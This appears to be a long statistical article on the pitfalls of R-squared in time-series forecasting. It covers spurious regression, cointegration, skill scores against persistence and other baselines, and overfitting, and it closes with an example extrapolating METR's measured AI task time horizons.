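A well-known rule of thumb is to suspect any regression in which R² is greater than d. Banerjee, Dolado and colleagues (1986), in *Exploring Equilibrium Relationships in Econometrics through Static Models*, credit the rule to Granger and Newbold. Because R² cannot exceed 1, the rule can only apply to regressions with a d below 1, where successive errors have a correlation above 0.5. Sheppard's levels regression is one example, with an R² of 0.99 and a d of 0.59.

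However, the rule misses many spurious regressions. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with one predictor, the average d was 0.32, higher than the average corrected R² of 0.26. They drew a stricter conclusion than the rule, writing that an economic regression with strongly autocorrelated errors is mis-specified "whatever the value of R² observed".

A low d also has a direct meaning for forecasts. Suppose y and x are independent random walks and the regression has slope $\hat\beta$. From one period to the next, its error changes by $\Delta y_t - \hat\beta \Delta x_t$, where Δ stands for a change. Since the two changes are unrelated, the sum of the squares is approximately

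$$\sum (\Delta \hat{e}_t)^2 \approx \sum (\Delta y_t)^2 + \hat\beta^2 \sum (\Delta x_t)^2 \ge \sum (\Delta y_t)^2$$

The left-hand side is the numerator of d, so it equals d × SSE. The right-hand side is the sum of squared errors of the persistence forecast. Hence

$$SSE \gtrsim \frac{SSE_{\text{persistence}}}{d}$$

With a d of 0.32, the regression's squared errors are at least three times those from repeating the last value. This is true even on the data used to fit the regression, and even though the regression uses the current value of x, which a forecaster would not yet know.

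### More data do not help

When observations are independent, the R² between two unrelated variables tends toward zero as the record grows. Its average for n observations is 1/(n − 1), or about 0.02 for 50 observations and 0.001 for 1,000. Phillips's *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1986) showed that independent random walks behave differently. As the record grows, their R² approaches a fixed but spread-out probability distribution, so one very long pair of walks may have an R² of 0.05 and another an R² of 0.6.

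The cause is the same scaling that keeps Nelson and Kang's R² steady. The simulations fit this explanation, since Yule's walks of ten values and Granger and Newbold's walks of 50 gave almost the same average R². Banerjee and colleagues state that Yule had proved R² tends to 1 in regressions between unrelated series of this kind, but neither Yule's experiments with random walks nor Phillips's limit supports that.

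Significance tests become more misleading as unrelated random walks get longer, because at a given R² the t-value grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations. An R² of 0.25 gives a t-value of 4 with 50 observations and 18 with 1,000. McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, simulated 10,000 pairs of random walks at each of several lengths. Tests at the 5% level found a false relation in 67% of pairs with 50 observations and in 93% with 1,000. Phillips proved that the Durbin-Watson statistic, d, approaches zero as the series get longer, so this warning sign also becomes clearer.

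Slow-moving stationary series are a milder case. For two unrelated first-order autoregressions with coefficient φ, the average R² is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

With φ = 0.9 this is 0.10 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 1,000, so a longer record lowers R² here. The approximation is poor for short records. Granger and Newbold used it to get an average R² of 0.47 for 20 observations, which is almost certainly too high, because their random walks are even more persistent and averaged only 0.26. The significance test, however, stays unreliable at any length. With φ = 0.8, McCallum found false relations in about 35% of pairs at both 50 and 1,000 observations.

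### Share prices and car production

Coen, Gomme and Kendall (1969), in *Lagged Relationships in Economic Forecasting*, hoped to forecast share prices a year or more ahead. They drew economic series on transparencies and slid them along the time axis until the movements matched, then used correlations and a regression program to choose the lags. British car production six quarters earlier accounted for the American S&P index with an R² of 0.94. Their best equation for the *Financial Times* index of British shares had an R² of 0.975.

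Coen and colleagues knew that shared trends might mislead them, so they ran a check with series of random numbers scattered around a straight line. They removed the line and calculated the correlations at different lags. The results were irregular, whereas the economic series had produced smooth curves with high peaks. They took this as evidence that their relationships were real.

Early in 1967, Coen and colleagues used an equation with an R² of 0.90 to forecast the *Financial Times* index from car production and commodity prices. The equation implied a severe fall before the end of the year, but the index rose from 318.5 in the first quarter to 397.8 in the fourth. They pointed out that a similar equation had successfully forecast a fall in 1966, and that the economy had run into a currency crisis in 1967. They argued that the government had begun to manage the economy differently.

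When Coen and colleagues presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society, J. P. Burman of the Bank of England advised scepticism about even an R² of 0.9 without a causal explanation. He had once published a regression with a correlation of 0.995 and a good causal explanation, but had to abandon it when its errors grew. Coen and colleagues replied that Kepler had published the laws of planetary motion without being able to explain them, and that reproducibility was what mattered.

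Box and Newbold (1971), in *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall*, took up that challenge. They repeated the check on artificial data, using five independent random walks instead of random numbers around a line. Even after they removed a straight-line trend from each walk, the correlations formed smooth curves with high peaks, as in the economic data. At the best lag, the correlations for all ten pairs of walks were significant by the usual test.

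Box and Newbold also re-estimated the share-price equation. The original method assumed that the errors were independent from quarter to quarter. Box and Newbold instead estimated how the errors were related, and found that the errors followed almost exactly a random walk. The estimated effect of car production shrank by two-thirds, and that of commodity prices shrank from −6.13 to −1.16, about one standard error from zero. This left little reason to prefer the equation to a forecast of no change.

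Finally, they compared the two methods on forecasts made from the end of 1963 onwards, using only earlier data each time.

| Quarters ahead | Mean squared error, regression | Mean squared error, no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 969 | 386 |
| 2 | 1,164 | 894 |
| 3 | 1,264 | 1,301 |
| 4 | 1,279 | 1,270 |
| 5 | 1,274 | 739 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 375 |

One quarter ahead, the regression was typically off by 31 points and the no-change forecast by 20. The figures for longer horizons are rough, because they come from as few as eleven overlapping forecasts. If the index were a random walk, the no-change errors should grow with the horizon, so their decline after three quarters is probably luck.

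One of the original results is harder to dismiss. When Coen and colleagues used year-on-year changes, the R² between car production and the S&P index fell from 0.94 to 0.52. Year-on-year changes in quarterly data overlap, which makes them autocorrelated, but for unrelated random walks this would produce an average R² of only about 0.05 here. However, the researchers had picked this pair and lag from many candidates, and the fit deteriorated after 1966.

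### What differencing throws away

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing series that appear highly autocorrelated, but not as a solution to every problem. They suggested building models in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. Some drifting series are related. The wholesale and retail prices of petrol, for example, can both drift far over the years, but competition stops the gap between them from growing without limit.

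Two series are cointegrated if each becomes stationary only after differencing, but some combination of their levels, $y_t - \lambda x_t$, is already stationary. Banerjee and colleagues objected that models built only on changes leave out these long-run relations, which are often the subject of economic theory.

Let x be a random walk whose shocks have a variance of 1, and let y equal x plus independent noise that also has a variance of 1. Over 100 periods, regressing y on x gives an R² of about 0.94, and here the two series really are related. Regressing the change in y on the change in x gives an R² of only about 0.33, because the change in y contains the noise from two periods. The table shows three ways to forecast y one period ahead.

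| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last value of y | 3 |
| Predict the change in y from the last change in x | 3 |
| Use the last value of x | 2 |

If y is above x today, it will probably fall back next period. A forecaster who looks only at the last change in x cannot see that gap, and does no better than persistence. An error-correction model puts the gap back into a model of changes:

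$$\Delta y_{t+1} = -\alpha (y_t - \lambda x_t) + \text{terms in past changes} + \text{error}$$

Here α is the share of the gap that closes each period, and it equals 1 in the example. In *Spurious Regressions*, Granger (2018) describes error-correction models as a solution in some cases.

Both spurious and cointegrated regressions can have a high R² in levels, so a high R² is not enough to distinguish them. Forecasters have to test whether the errors return to zero or wander like a random walk, which is difficult if the errors return slowly. In simulations of cointegrated series, Banerjee and colleagues found that the tests often failed to detect the relation and that estimates of λ could be far off. In one case where the true coefficient was −2, the average bias was 0.59 with 33 observations and 0.47 with 66, although in theory it should roughly halve when the sample doubles. The bias was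 smaller when R² was closer to 1, so a high R² is useful once the forecaster has good reason to believe the series are cointegrated.

### Does modelling the errors solve the problem?

McCallum thinks that the danger of spurious regression is exaggerated. In the simulations with 50 observations, d was below 1 in 99.5% of the regressions between random walks, and in longer samples it was below 1 in all of them. No competent researcher, McCallum argues, would stop there. The natural next step is to assume that each error is ρ times the previous one plus a new shock $v_t$. Subtracting ρ times last period's equation then gives

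$$y_t - \rho y_{t-1} = a(1-\rho) + \beta (x_t - \rho x_{t-1}) + v_t$$

If ρ is close to 1, this is almost the same as differencing, except that the data determine how much of the previous value to subtract. The table shows how often McCallum's 5% tests found a false relation before and after this correction.

| Series | 50 observations: before | After | 1,000 observations: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
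| Random walks | 67% | 8.8% | 93% | 5.3% |
| Autoregressions with φ = 0.8 | 34% | 6.5% | 36% | 5.2% |

Banerjee and colleagues had written that automatic corrections of this kind were "no escape". McCallum's results contradict them for pure random walks, but they were closer to the truth for random walks with added noise, which have a more complicated error structure. The same correction still left false relations in 13% to 17% of regressions on these noisy series. When McCallum added a further term to the error model, the rate fell to 5% with 1,000 observations but only to 14% with 50.

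The argument fails for series that share a steady trend, which McCallum did not simulate. The two unrelated series from earlier, which each rise by 1 unit a month with noise of 5 units, have an R² of 0.96 over 120 months. The trend in x almost exactly cancels the trend in y, so the errors are nearly pure noise and d is close to 2. A conscientious researcher would see nothing to correct, and the errors would probably pass a test for cointegration as well. The researcher would have to difference the series or add time as a second predictor to discover that x is useless.

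In his 1980 paper *Econometrics: Alchemy or Science*, David Hendry showed that cumulative rainfall in the United Kingdom, a running total that can only go up, could appear to explain the British price level. He presented this as a new theory of inflation based on an unnamed variable and its square. The first version fitted well but had autocorrelated errors and predicted badly. Hendry then assumed first-order autoregressive errors, as McCallum would later recommend. The fit became excellent, the coefficients were highly significant, the errors showed no obvious autocorrelation and the equation passed a test of its predictions.

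McCallum's evidence is also about significance tests, and the correction does not make R² more informative. The corrected model uses last period's error, so its predictions depend heavily on the last value of y. If the software calculates R² from those predictions, a random walk of 100 periods will give an R² of about 0.94, as a persistence forecast does, whether or not x has any effect. R² can therefore rise even as the false relation disappears. To find out what x contributes, a forecaster has to compare the model's errors with those of the same model without x.

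## R-squared against a stronger baseline than the mean

The denominator of R², SST, is the sum of squared errors from predicting the mean. For a harder test, a forecaster can keep the rest of the formula and replace SST with the squared errors of a better simple forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{SSE}{SSE_b}$$

Here SSE_b is the baseline's sum of squared errors on the same observations. This ratio is a skill score, a standard idea in weather forecasting. *Forecast verification* defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, such as persistence or random chance. As with R², a score of 0 means no gain over the baseline, and a negative score means the baseline was more accurate.

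R² is a skill score with the observed mean as its baseline. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) cites Murphy's 1988 work on skill scores for this interpretation. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) gives a general formula that accepts any forecast as the baseline and reduces to R² when the baseline is the observed mean.

### Converting R-squared into skill

Many papers report only R². A reader can still work out the skill from the baseline's own R² on the same data, written R²_b. By definition, SSE = (1 − R²)SST and SSE_b = (1 − R²_b)SST. SST cancels when one is divided by the other, which leaves

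$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{1-R^2}{1-R^2_b} = \frac{R^2 - R^2_b}{1 - R^2_b}$$

The numerator is the model's gain over the baseline, and the denominator is the gain a perfect forecast would make. The table applies the formula to a model with an R² of 0.98.

| R² of the baseline | Skill of the model |
|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.975 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −1.0 |

Suppose a model has an R-squared of 0.98. If persistence, which forecasts each value by repeating the last one, scores 0.975 on the same data, the model's total squared error is a fifth smaller than that of persistence, and its root-mean-square error is about 11% smaller. If persistence scores 0.99, the model's total squared error is twice as large as that of persistence.

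Rounding R² can change the calculated skill a lot. A reported R² of 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so against a baseline with an R² of exactly 0.975, the skill could be anything from 0 to 0.40. It is safer to calculate skill from the errors themselves.

A good model can have low skill. For a first-order autoregression, even the best possible forecast from past values has a skill of only (1 − ρ)/2 over persistence, or 0.005 when ρ = 0.99.

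### Removing the trend and the season

The first baseline to try for a trending series is the trend. Wooldridge (1991), in *A note on computing r-squared and adjusted r-squared*, removed the trend and season from the outcome before computing SST. Otherwise, according to the course notes *Spurious regression*, SST overstates the variance of the outcome.

The calculation for a straight-line trend has three steps:

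1. Regress the outcome on time and keep the residuals, $\ddot{y}_t$.
2. Regress these residuals on the predictors and time, and find the SSE.
3. Compute $1 - SSE / \sum \ddot{y}_t^2$.

The SSE in the second step is the same as in an ordinary regression of the outcome on the predictors and time. Subtracting a line from the outcome doesn't change the residuals, because the regression also fits a linear trend. Only the denominator of R² changes. It is now the SSE of the fitted trend line, so the detrended R² is a skill score with that line as the baseline.

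Wooldridge's textbook illustrates the method with US housing investment per person and an index of house prices, both in logarithms, from 1947 to 1988. *Time Series Part 1* and the Greek course slides *Επενδύσεις σε Σπίτια* ("Investment in Houses") reproduce the regressions. The total sum of squares (SST) is 1.2206.

| Predictors of housing investment | SSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.9663 | 0.208 |
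| Time | 0.811 | 0.335 |
| Price and time | 0.8047 | 0.341 |

When price is the only regressor, a 1% higher price is associated with 1.24% more investment, and the estimate is statistically significant. When the regression also includes time, the price coefficient changes sign and is no longer significant. The R² of this second regression is 0.341, but that includes the variation explained by the trend. The detrended R² is 1 − 0.8047/0.811, or 0.008, so price explains less than 1% of the variation in investment that remains after the trend is removed.

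An adjusted version divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. The regression on price and time estimates three parameters and the trend line two, so the adjusted figure is 1 − (0.8047/39)/(0.811/40), or −0.018. The software output in the Greek slides gives −0.043 because it divides the second sum by 41 instead of 40, treating the detrended residuals as raw data and ignoring the slope already estimated.

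If the series has a regular seasonal pattern, the regression in the first step also includes a dummy variable for every season but one, each equal to 1 in its own season and 0 otherwise. *Basic Regression Analysis with Time Series Data* (2013), Cengage Learning's slides for Wooldridge's textbook, recommends this for judging how much the predictors explain. A temperature model that reproduces only the average seasonal cycle would then have an R-squared of about 0 instead of 0.93.

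Detrending works well when a series scatters around a line, but not when it wanders away from one. For a long random walk of n periods, the expected variance around a fitted line is about s²n/15, where s² is the variance of each shock. The persistence forecast therefore has a detrended R² of roughly 1 − 15/n. Over 100 periods that is 0.85, compared with an ordinary R² of 0.94, and both are far too high for a forecast that only repeats the last value. Even the housing data have some of this problem. In *Time Series Part 1*, each year's error around the fitted relation carries over to the next year with a coefficient of 0.46, so last year's value contains information that the trend line leaves out.

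### A random walk with drift as the baseline

Andrew Harvey's 1989 book *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models, and the Kalman Filter* uses a random walk with drift as the baseline. This forecast takes the last value and adds the average change. SAS's *The UCM Procedure*, the manual for a forecasting program, gives the formula for Harvey's measure, R²_D:

$$R^2_D = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{SSE}{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(\Delta y_t - \overline{\Delta y})^2}$$

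Here Δy_t is the change from one period to the next and $\overline{\Delta y}$ is the average change. The factor (n − 1)/n appears because n observations have n − 1 changes between them.

R²_D distinguishes between two cases that have similar values of ordinary R². In the first, a straight line is fitted to 120 months of the series that rises by 1 unit a month with noise of 5 units. R² is 0.98. The errors have a variance of about 25, while the monthly changes have a variance of 50 because each contains the noise from two months. R²_D is therefore about 0.5, and the line is better than a random walk with drift. In the second, a line is fitted to 1,000 periods of a random walk with a drift of 0.1s. R² is about 0.93, but the variance around the line is about 67s², compared with s² for the baseline, so R²_D is about −66.

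Another example from Wooldridge's textbook shows the same effect in real data. It regresses the logarithm of US hourly wages on the logarithm of output per hour and on time, using 41 annual observations. R² is 0.971. The reported results imply an SSE of 0.0310, while the yearly changes in log wages have a sum of squared deviations of only 0.0172. R²_D is therefore 1 − (40/41)(0.0310/0.0172), or −0.76. A regression of the change in log wages on the change in log output per hour has an R² of 0.364. This R² already uses the harder baseline, because its SST is the same sum of squares that appears in the denominator of Harvey's R²_D. The regression in changes is therefore more accurate than the regression in levels, despite its much lower R².

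Harvey's seasonal version, R²_S, replaces the overall average change with a separate average for each season. With monthly data, the steps are:

1. Average all the January-to-February changes, then all the February-to-March changes, and so on.
2. Forecast each month as the previous month's value plus the usual change into that month.
3. Divide the model's mean squared error by that of these forecasts, and subtract the result from 1.

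Theil's U makes the same kind of comparison with a simpler baseline, the persistence forecast. *Measuring Predictability* (Diebold and Kilian, 1997) defines it for forecasts one period ahead as the expected squared error divided by the expected squared change. This U equals one minus the skill over persistence, so a value above 1 means persistence did better. For the one-quarter-ahead share-price forecasts that Box and Newbold tested, U is 969/386, or 2.5, and the skill is −1.5. Some authors take the square root, which gives 1.6 here. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is a related measure that uses absolute errors.

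### What the past of the series already explains

A random walk is a crude summary of a series' past, and a better baseline would use the past as well as possible. Nelson (1976), in *The Interpretation of R2 in Autoregressive-Moving Average Time Series Models*, took up the case of models that forecast a series only from its own past values and shocks. If such a model is correct, its errors are the innovations, the part of each value that nobody could predict from the past. In a long record of a stationary series, its R² is then

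$$R^2_{\text{past}} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the innovations}}{\text{variance of the series}}$$

This number is a property of the series, and for a first-order autoregression it equals ρ². The blog post *measuring predictability* (2015) answers a reader who asked what ratio of forecast error to overall variation is reasonable. It argues that no R² is high enough to prove in general that a forecaster has done a good job.

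Bhansali (1993), in *Estimation of the Prediction Error Variance and an R2 Measure*, uses the same formula at any horizon h, with the variance of the h-step error in place of the innovation variance. Diebold and Kilian wanted a measure that also works for series with no fixed variance, so they replaced the variance of the series with the expected loss of a forecast at a longer horizon k. With squared errors, the predictability of a random walk j steps ahead is then 1 − j/k. With j = 1 and k = 40, that is 0.975, even though no forecast based on the walk's past can beat persistence.

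David Pierce's 1979 article on R² measures for time series took the next step. Part of what an ordinary R² counts as explained, Pierce argued, comes merely from past values of the outcome. Pierce therefore used the innovation variance as the variation to be explained:

$$R^2_{\text{added}} = 1 - \frac{\text{error variance of the full model}}{\text{variance of the innovations}}$$

This is the skill of the full model over the best forecast from the series' own past. The three quantities fit together as

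$$1 - R^2 = (1 - R^2_{\text{past}})(1 - R^2_{\text{added}})$$

Pierce was also concerned that differencing can change R² drastically. For example, a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.9 and a variance of 1 has innovations with a variance of 0.19 and changes with a variance of 0.20. Because the last value is known, forecasting the next change gives the same errors as forecasting the next level. If a new predictor then removes a fifth of the remaining error variance, R² rises from 0.81 to about 0.85 for levels, but from 0.05 to 0.24 for changes.

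| Model | Error variance | R² for levels | R² for changes | Pierce's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past only | 0.190 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Own past and the new predictor | 0.152 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Only Pierce's measure has the same value for levels and changes. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the innovation variance, and a poor model of the series' past makes the new predictor look more useful than it is. The predictor also has to be available when the forecast is made. If the model uses this month's advertising to explain this month's sales, a forecaster could not have achieved the 0.20 gain last month.

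### Combining the mean and the last value

Weather forecasters call the long-run average climatology. For a stationary series, persistence is more accurate than climatology when the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon is above 0.5, and less accurate when it is below. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either alone. Meteorologists had known this for about 30 years by then, but it had little effect on their choice of baseline.

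The best combination of the mean and the last value puts a weight of ρ_h, the autocorrelation at horizon h, on the last value and the rest on the mean. Its R² is ρ_h². When ρ_h is 0.5, the mean and persistence (repeating the last value) both have an R² of 0, and the combination has an R² of 0.25. A complicated model with an R² of 0.25 would have a skill of 0.25 against either simple forecast but a skill of 0 against their combination.

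Some baselines are easy to beat only at certain horizons. Bennett, Robertson and colleagues compared four baselines for river forecasts up to nine days ahead in *Selecting reference streamflow forecasts to demonstrate the performance of NWP-forced streamflow forecasts*. Climatology was very easy to beat at short horizons, when the current flow is a good predictor of the next day's, and persistence was a poor baseline beyond one day. The other two were runs of a hydrological model, one with no future rain and the other with rainfall drawn from past records. Both start from the current state of the river basin, so beating them requires a useful rainfall forecast.

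### River flows and the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists have argued for decades about the baseline in the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, their name for R². *Do Nash values have value?* (Schaefli and Gupta, 2007) recalls an earlier study of high mountain rivers, in which trying random values for a model's seven parameters was enough to produce efficiencies above 0.9. Predicting the average flow for each calendar day already gave an efficiency of 0.85. A model with an efficiency of 0.90 would have a squared error only one-third lower than that of the calendar-day average.

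The "benchmark efficiency" proposed by Schaefli and Gupta is the skill score under another name. The calendar-day average is a natural baseline for seasonal rivers. For rivers that depend mainly on rain, they suggested a baseline that multiplies daily rainfall by the share that normally reaches the river, averages the result over several days and delays it by a day or two. The table shows their results for the Leaf River in Mississippi and the Rietholzbach in Switzerland, each simulated with a different model.

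| River and period | Efficiency of the model | Efficiency of the rainfall baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, 1948 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, 1978 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Rietholzbach, 1987–2000 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

All three efficiencies are 0.87. The Leaf River model, whose parameters came from the 1948 data, appears to have worked equally well in 1978 when judged by efficiency, but considerably worse when judged by skill score. The 1978 comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, though, because the baseline's delay and averaging period were chosen to suit that year and the model's parameters were not.

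*Setting the Bar* (2026) reached similar conclusions on larger samples. It found that simple, uncalibrated models can reach efficiencies of 0.8 or more, particularly in humid or snowy river basins, so a fixed threshold for a "good" score is misleading. The paper proposes using a simple model to set a lower and an upper benchmark for each basin.

Gründemann and colleagues compared the US National Water Model with 17 simple baselines at about 4,900 river gauges. They found considerable limits to the model's performance in about a third of the basins used to calibrate it, and in about half of those where its parameters came from other basins. Some of the affected basins had respectable scores, so a map of low scores would have missed them. In the basins with parameters from elsewhere, however, the baselines had an advantage because they used past flows at the gauge itself. The test also used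 daily averages, although the model's main purpose is to forecast floods from hour to hour.

Gründemann and colleagues mainly used the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation with penalties for the wrong average and the wrong amount of variation. Knoben, Freer and Woods showed that predicting the mean flow scores 1 − √2, or about −0.41, on this measure, rather than the 0 it scores on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. A model that scores −0.2 is therefore better than the mean on the Kling–Gupta efficiency, but a model with that score on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is worse than the mean.

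Despite these proposals, *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) reports that hydrologists still rarely make formal comparisons with any baseline other than the long-term mean.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A stronger baseline makes the score more informative but harder to compare across papers. The table uses the earlier example of monthly temperatures that follow a sine wave with a swing of 10 degrees and noise of 2 degrees. Every row has the same model, which predicts the seasonal cycle exactly and has a mean squared error of 4.

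| Baseline | Mean squared error of baseline | Skill of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean (R²) | 54 | 0.93 |
| Last month's value plus the average change (R²_D) | 21.4 | 0.81 |
| Last month's value plus the usual change for the month (R²_S) | 8 | 0.50 |
| Same month last year | 8 | 0.50 |
| Long-run average for the month | 4 | 0 |

Forecasts with a skill of 0.81 in one paper and 0.50 in another may therefore be equally good. Even with the same type of baseline, skill depends on how predictable each series is.

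Researchers can also make their models look better by choosing a weak baseline. Persistence is a strong baseline for a slow-moving series but a weak one for white noise, where its squared errors are twice those of the mean. Predicting the mean of white noise therefore has an R² of 0 but a skill of 0.5 over persistence. cau83, a forecaster who asked about R²_D on a SAS support forum, reported that its median on a sample of forecasts was 0.35, compared with 0.19 for adjusted R². The random walk was probably easier to beat than the mean for many of those series. In Schaefli and Gupta's results for the Leaf River in 1948, removing the averaging over several days from the rainfall baseline lowered its efficiency to −0.90 and raised the model's skill from 0.72 to 0.93.

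Reporting several baselines makes this harder. But choosing the best of many baselines after seeing the test results biases the comparison against the model, since that baseline may have scored best by luck. Gründemann and colleagues set up their baselines on five years of data and tested them on other years. A forecaster can likewise choose the baseline using only the earlier data.

A baseline should also use only information that was available when the forecast was made. Fitted trends and average changes often break this rule because they come from the whole record. For a random walk of 150 periods, a line fitted to the whole record has a mean squared error of about 10s², but extending a line one period beyond its data gives about 21s². Using later data makes the baseline more accurate, so the model's skill looks too low. The mean in SST has the same problem when it includes the observations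 being forecast, which is why finance researchers often use the average of past returns instead.

The baseline also has to have the same horizon as the forecast. For daily data with ρ = 0.99, the best forecast 30 days ahead has an R² of 0.55 and persistence at that horizon has 0.48, so the skill is 0.13. If the forecaster used yesterday's value as the baseline for each day, that baseline's R² would be 0.98 and the skill would be about −22. Similarly, if a statistics office takes two months to publish a figure, the persistence forecast has to start from the last figure available when the forecast was made.

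## Why a close fit to the past may not carry forward

A model can beat a strong baseline on the data used to fit it and still forecast badly. The model may have fitted noise, or several different curves may fit the past data equally well but diverge later. The process that generates the data may change, or the forecasts may need to extend further ahead than the fitted values did. Each of these problems can occur when in-sample R² is high, and fitting noise raises it.

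### Fitting noise

Overfitting means adjusting a model to accidents in the data that will not recur. Suppose a forecaster has 25 observations of pure noise and regresses them on 12 variables that have nothing to do with them. The expected R² is 0.5. For k useless predictors and n independent observations with normally distributed noise, the general result is

$$E[R^2] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

After the mean is subtracted, n observations can vary in n − 1 independent directions. On average, noise varies equally in each direction, and each predictor lets least squares fit the variation in one more of them.

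Adjusted R² corrects for this:

$$R^2_{adj} = 1 - (1-R^2)\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

With an R² of 0.5, 25 observations and 12 predictors, adjusted R² is 1 − 0.5 × 24/12 = 0, which correctly indicates that the predictors explain nothing. But it still overstates how well the model will forecast. The table assumes 25 observations, noise with a variance of 1, and random, normally distributed predictors. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error for a new observation is (1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − k − 2), where n is the number of observations and k the number of predictors.

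| Useless predictors | Expected R² | Expected adjusted R² | Mean squared error, fitting data | Mean squared error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.24 | 4.78 |

With 12 useless predictors, the model's squared errors on new data are more than twice those from predicting the mean, even though adjusted R² is 0. Adjusted R² estimates how well the model would do with the true coefficients, but a forecaster has to use estimated ones.

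Adjusted R² is also right only on average. In the example with 12 predictors, its standard deviation from sample to sample is 0.28, so a value of 0.3 would not be surprising. Adding a predictor raises adjusted R² whenever the absolute value of the predictor's t-value is above 1, which happens for about a third of useless predictors.

Adjusted R² corrects only for the predictors in the final model. If a forecaster tries 50 unrelated variables on 25 observations and keeps the one that fits best, R² will typically be about 0.24, and adjusting for one predictor lowers it only to about 0.20.

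Adjusted R² does not correct for SST being a weak benchmark either. For the persistence forecast of a 100-period random walk, adjusting for one predictor lowers R² only from 0.940 to 0.939.

### Why a better fit can mean a worse forecast

Suppose 25 observations scatter around a true mean of 100, and their sample mean is 101. The sum of squared errors around 101 is smaller than the sum around 100 by 25 × 1², or 25. But if we use 101 to forecast 25 new observations, the expected sum of squared errors is 25 larger than it would be with a forecast of 100.

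Peter Reinhard Hansen showed in *In-Sample Fit and Out-of-Sample Fit* (2009) that, for a broad class of models in large samples, a model that fits better in-sample than the true parameter values is expected to fit worse than them out-of-sample by the same amount. A forecaster who picks the best-fitting of many similar models is therefore likely to pick one that benefited most from noise, which Hansen called a winner's curse.

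The theorem compares estimated parameters with the true ones and assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old. It does not imply that forecasters should prefer models that fit badly, because adding a relevant predictor usually reduces the errors on both old and new data.

### Curves that agree and then part

Even without overfitting, the record may be too short to show which curve is right. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. Logistic growth starts the same way but slows and levels off at a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. When the logistic curve has reached a given share of its ceiling, it is lower than the matching exponential by the same share. At a tenth of the ceiling the gap is 10%, which moderate noise can hide.

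The table continues both curves from that point. Values are multiples of the logistic curve's ceiling, and time is in doubling times of the exponential curve.

| Doublings later | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 0.88 |

Both curves would have had nearly the same R² if fitted to the data up to the first row, but six doublings later, one forecast is eight times the other.

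### A change in the process

A curve that fit the past can also stop fitting when the trend changes. For example, if a series without noise rises by 1 unit a month for four years and then by 2 units a month for one year, a straight line fitted to all 60 months has an R² of 0.986 and a typical error of 2.3 units. If the faster growth continues, the line will be 18 units too low one year after the record ends.

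The warning sign in the residuals is that the line is too low in each of the last nine months, and the gap widens every month. R² does not depend on the order of the errors, so its value would be the same for harmless scatter of the same size.

Sudden shifts in level cause a different problem. If demand jumps permanently from about 100 units to about 150, a model built around the old mean is about 50 units too low every month until someone re-estimates it. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, makes that large error only once. Clements and Hendry argued in *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) that shifts of this kind are the main cause of serious forecast failures in economics. This helps explain why crude forecasts that start from the last value often beat models that fit the past much better.

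When a forecast misses, forecasters can rarely tell from a short record whether they chose the wrong curve or the process changed. The growth of AI capabilities is a good example, because several groups fitted curves to the same data, and those curves can now be compared with later measurements.

### A straight line through AI time horizons

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method in four steps:

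1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The original set had 170, which took from one second to 30 hours.
2. Run each AI model on the tasks several times.
3. Fit a logistic curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The task length at which the chance is 50% is the model's time horizon.
4. Regress the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date.

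The horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The regression gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues reported an R² of at least 0.96, depending on the data and method. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives METR's figure as 0.98.

The horizons grew more than 3,000-fold in six years, so almost any curve that rises steadily on a log scale would have had a high R². Overfitting is not the problem with this line, because it has only two parameters, and a useless predictor of 12 independent observations would have an expected R² of 0.09. Kwa and colleagues did not fit curves with more parameters because they thought that, with 12 models, these would be more likely to overfit than to forecast accurately.

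Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Extending the trend 634 days to 20 November 2026 gives 3.06 more doublings, or a horizon of about 7.8 hours. The two ends of the interval for the doubling time give 5.8 and 13.2 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on that date a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest horizon was 3.5 times what the trend implied.

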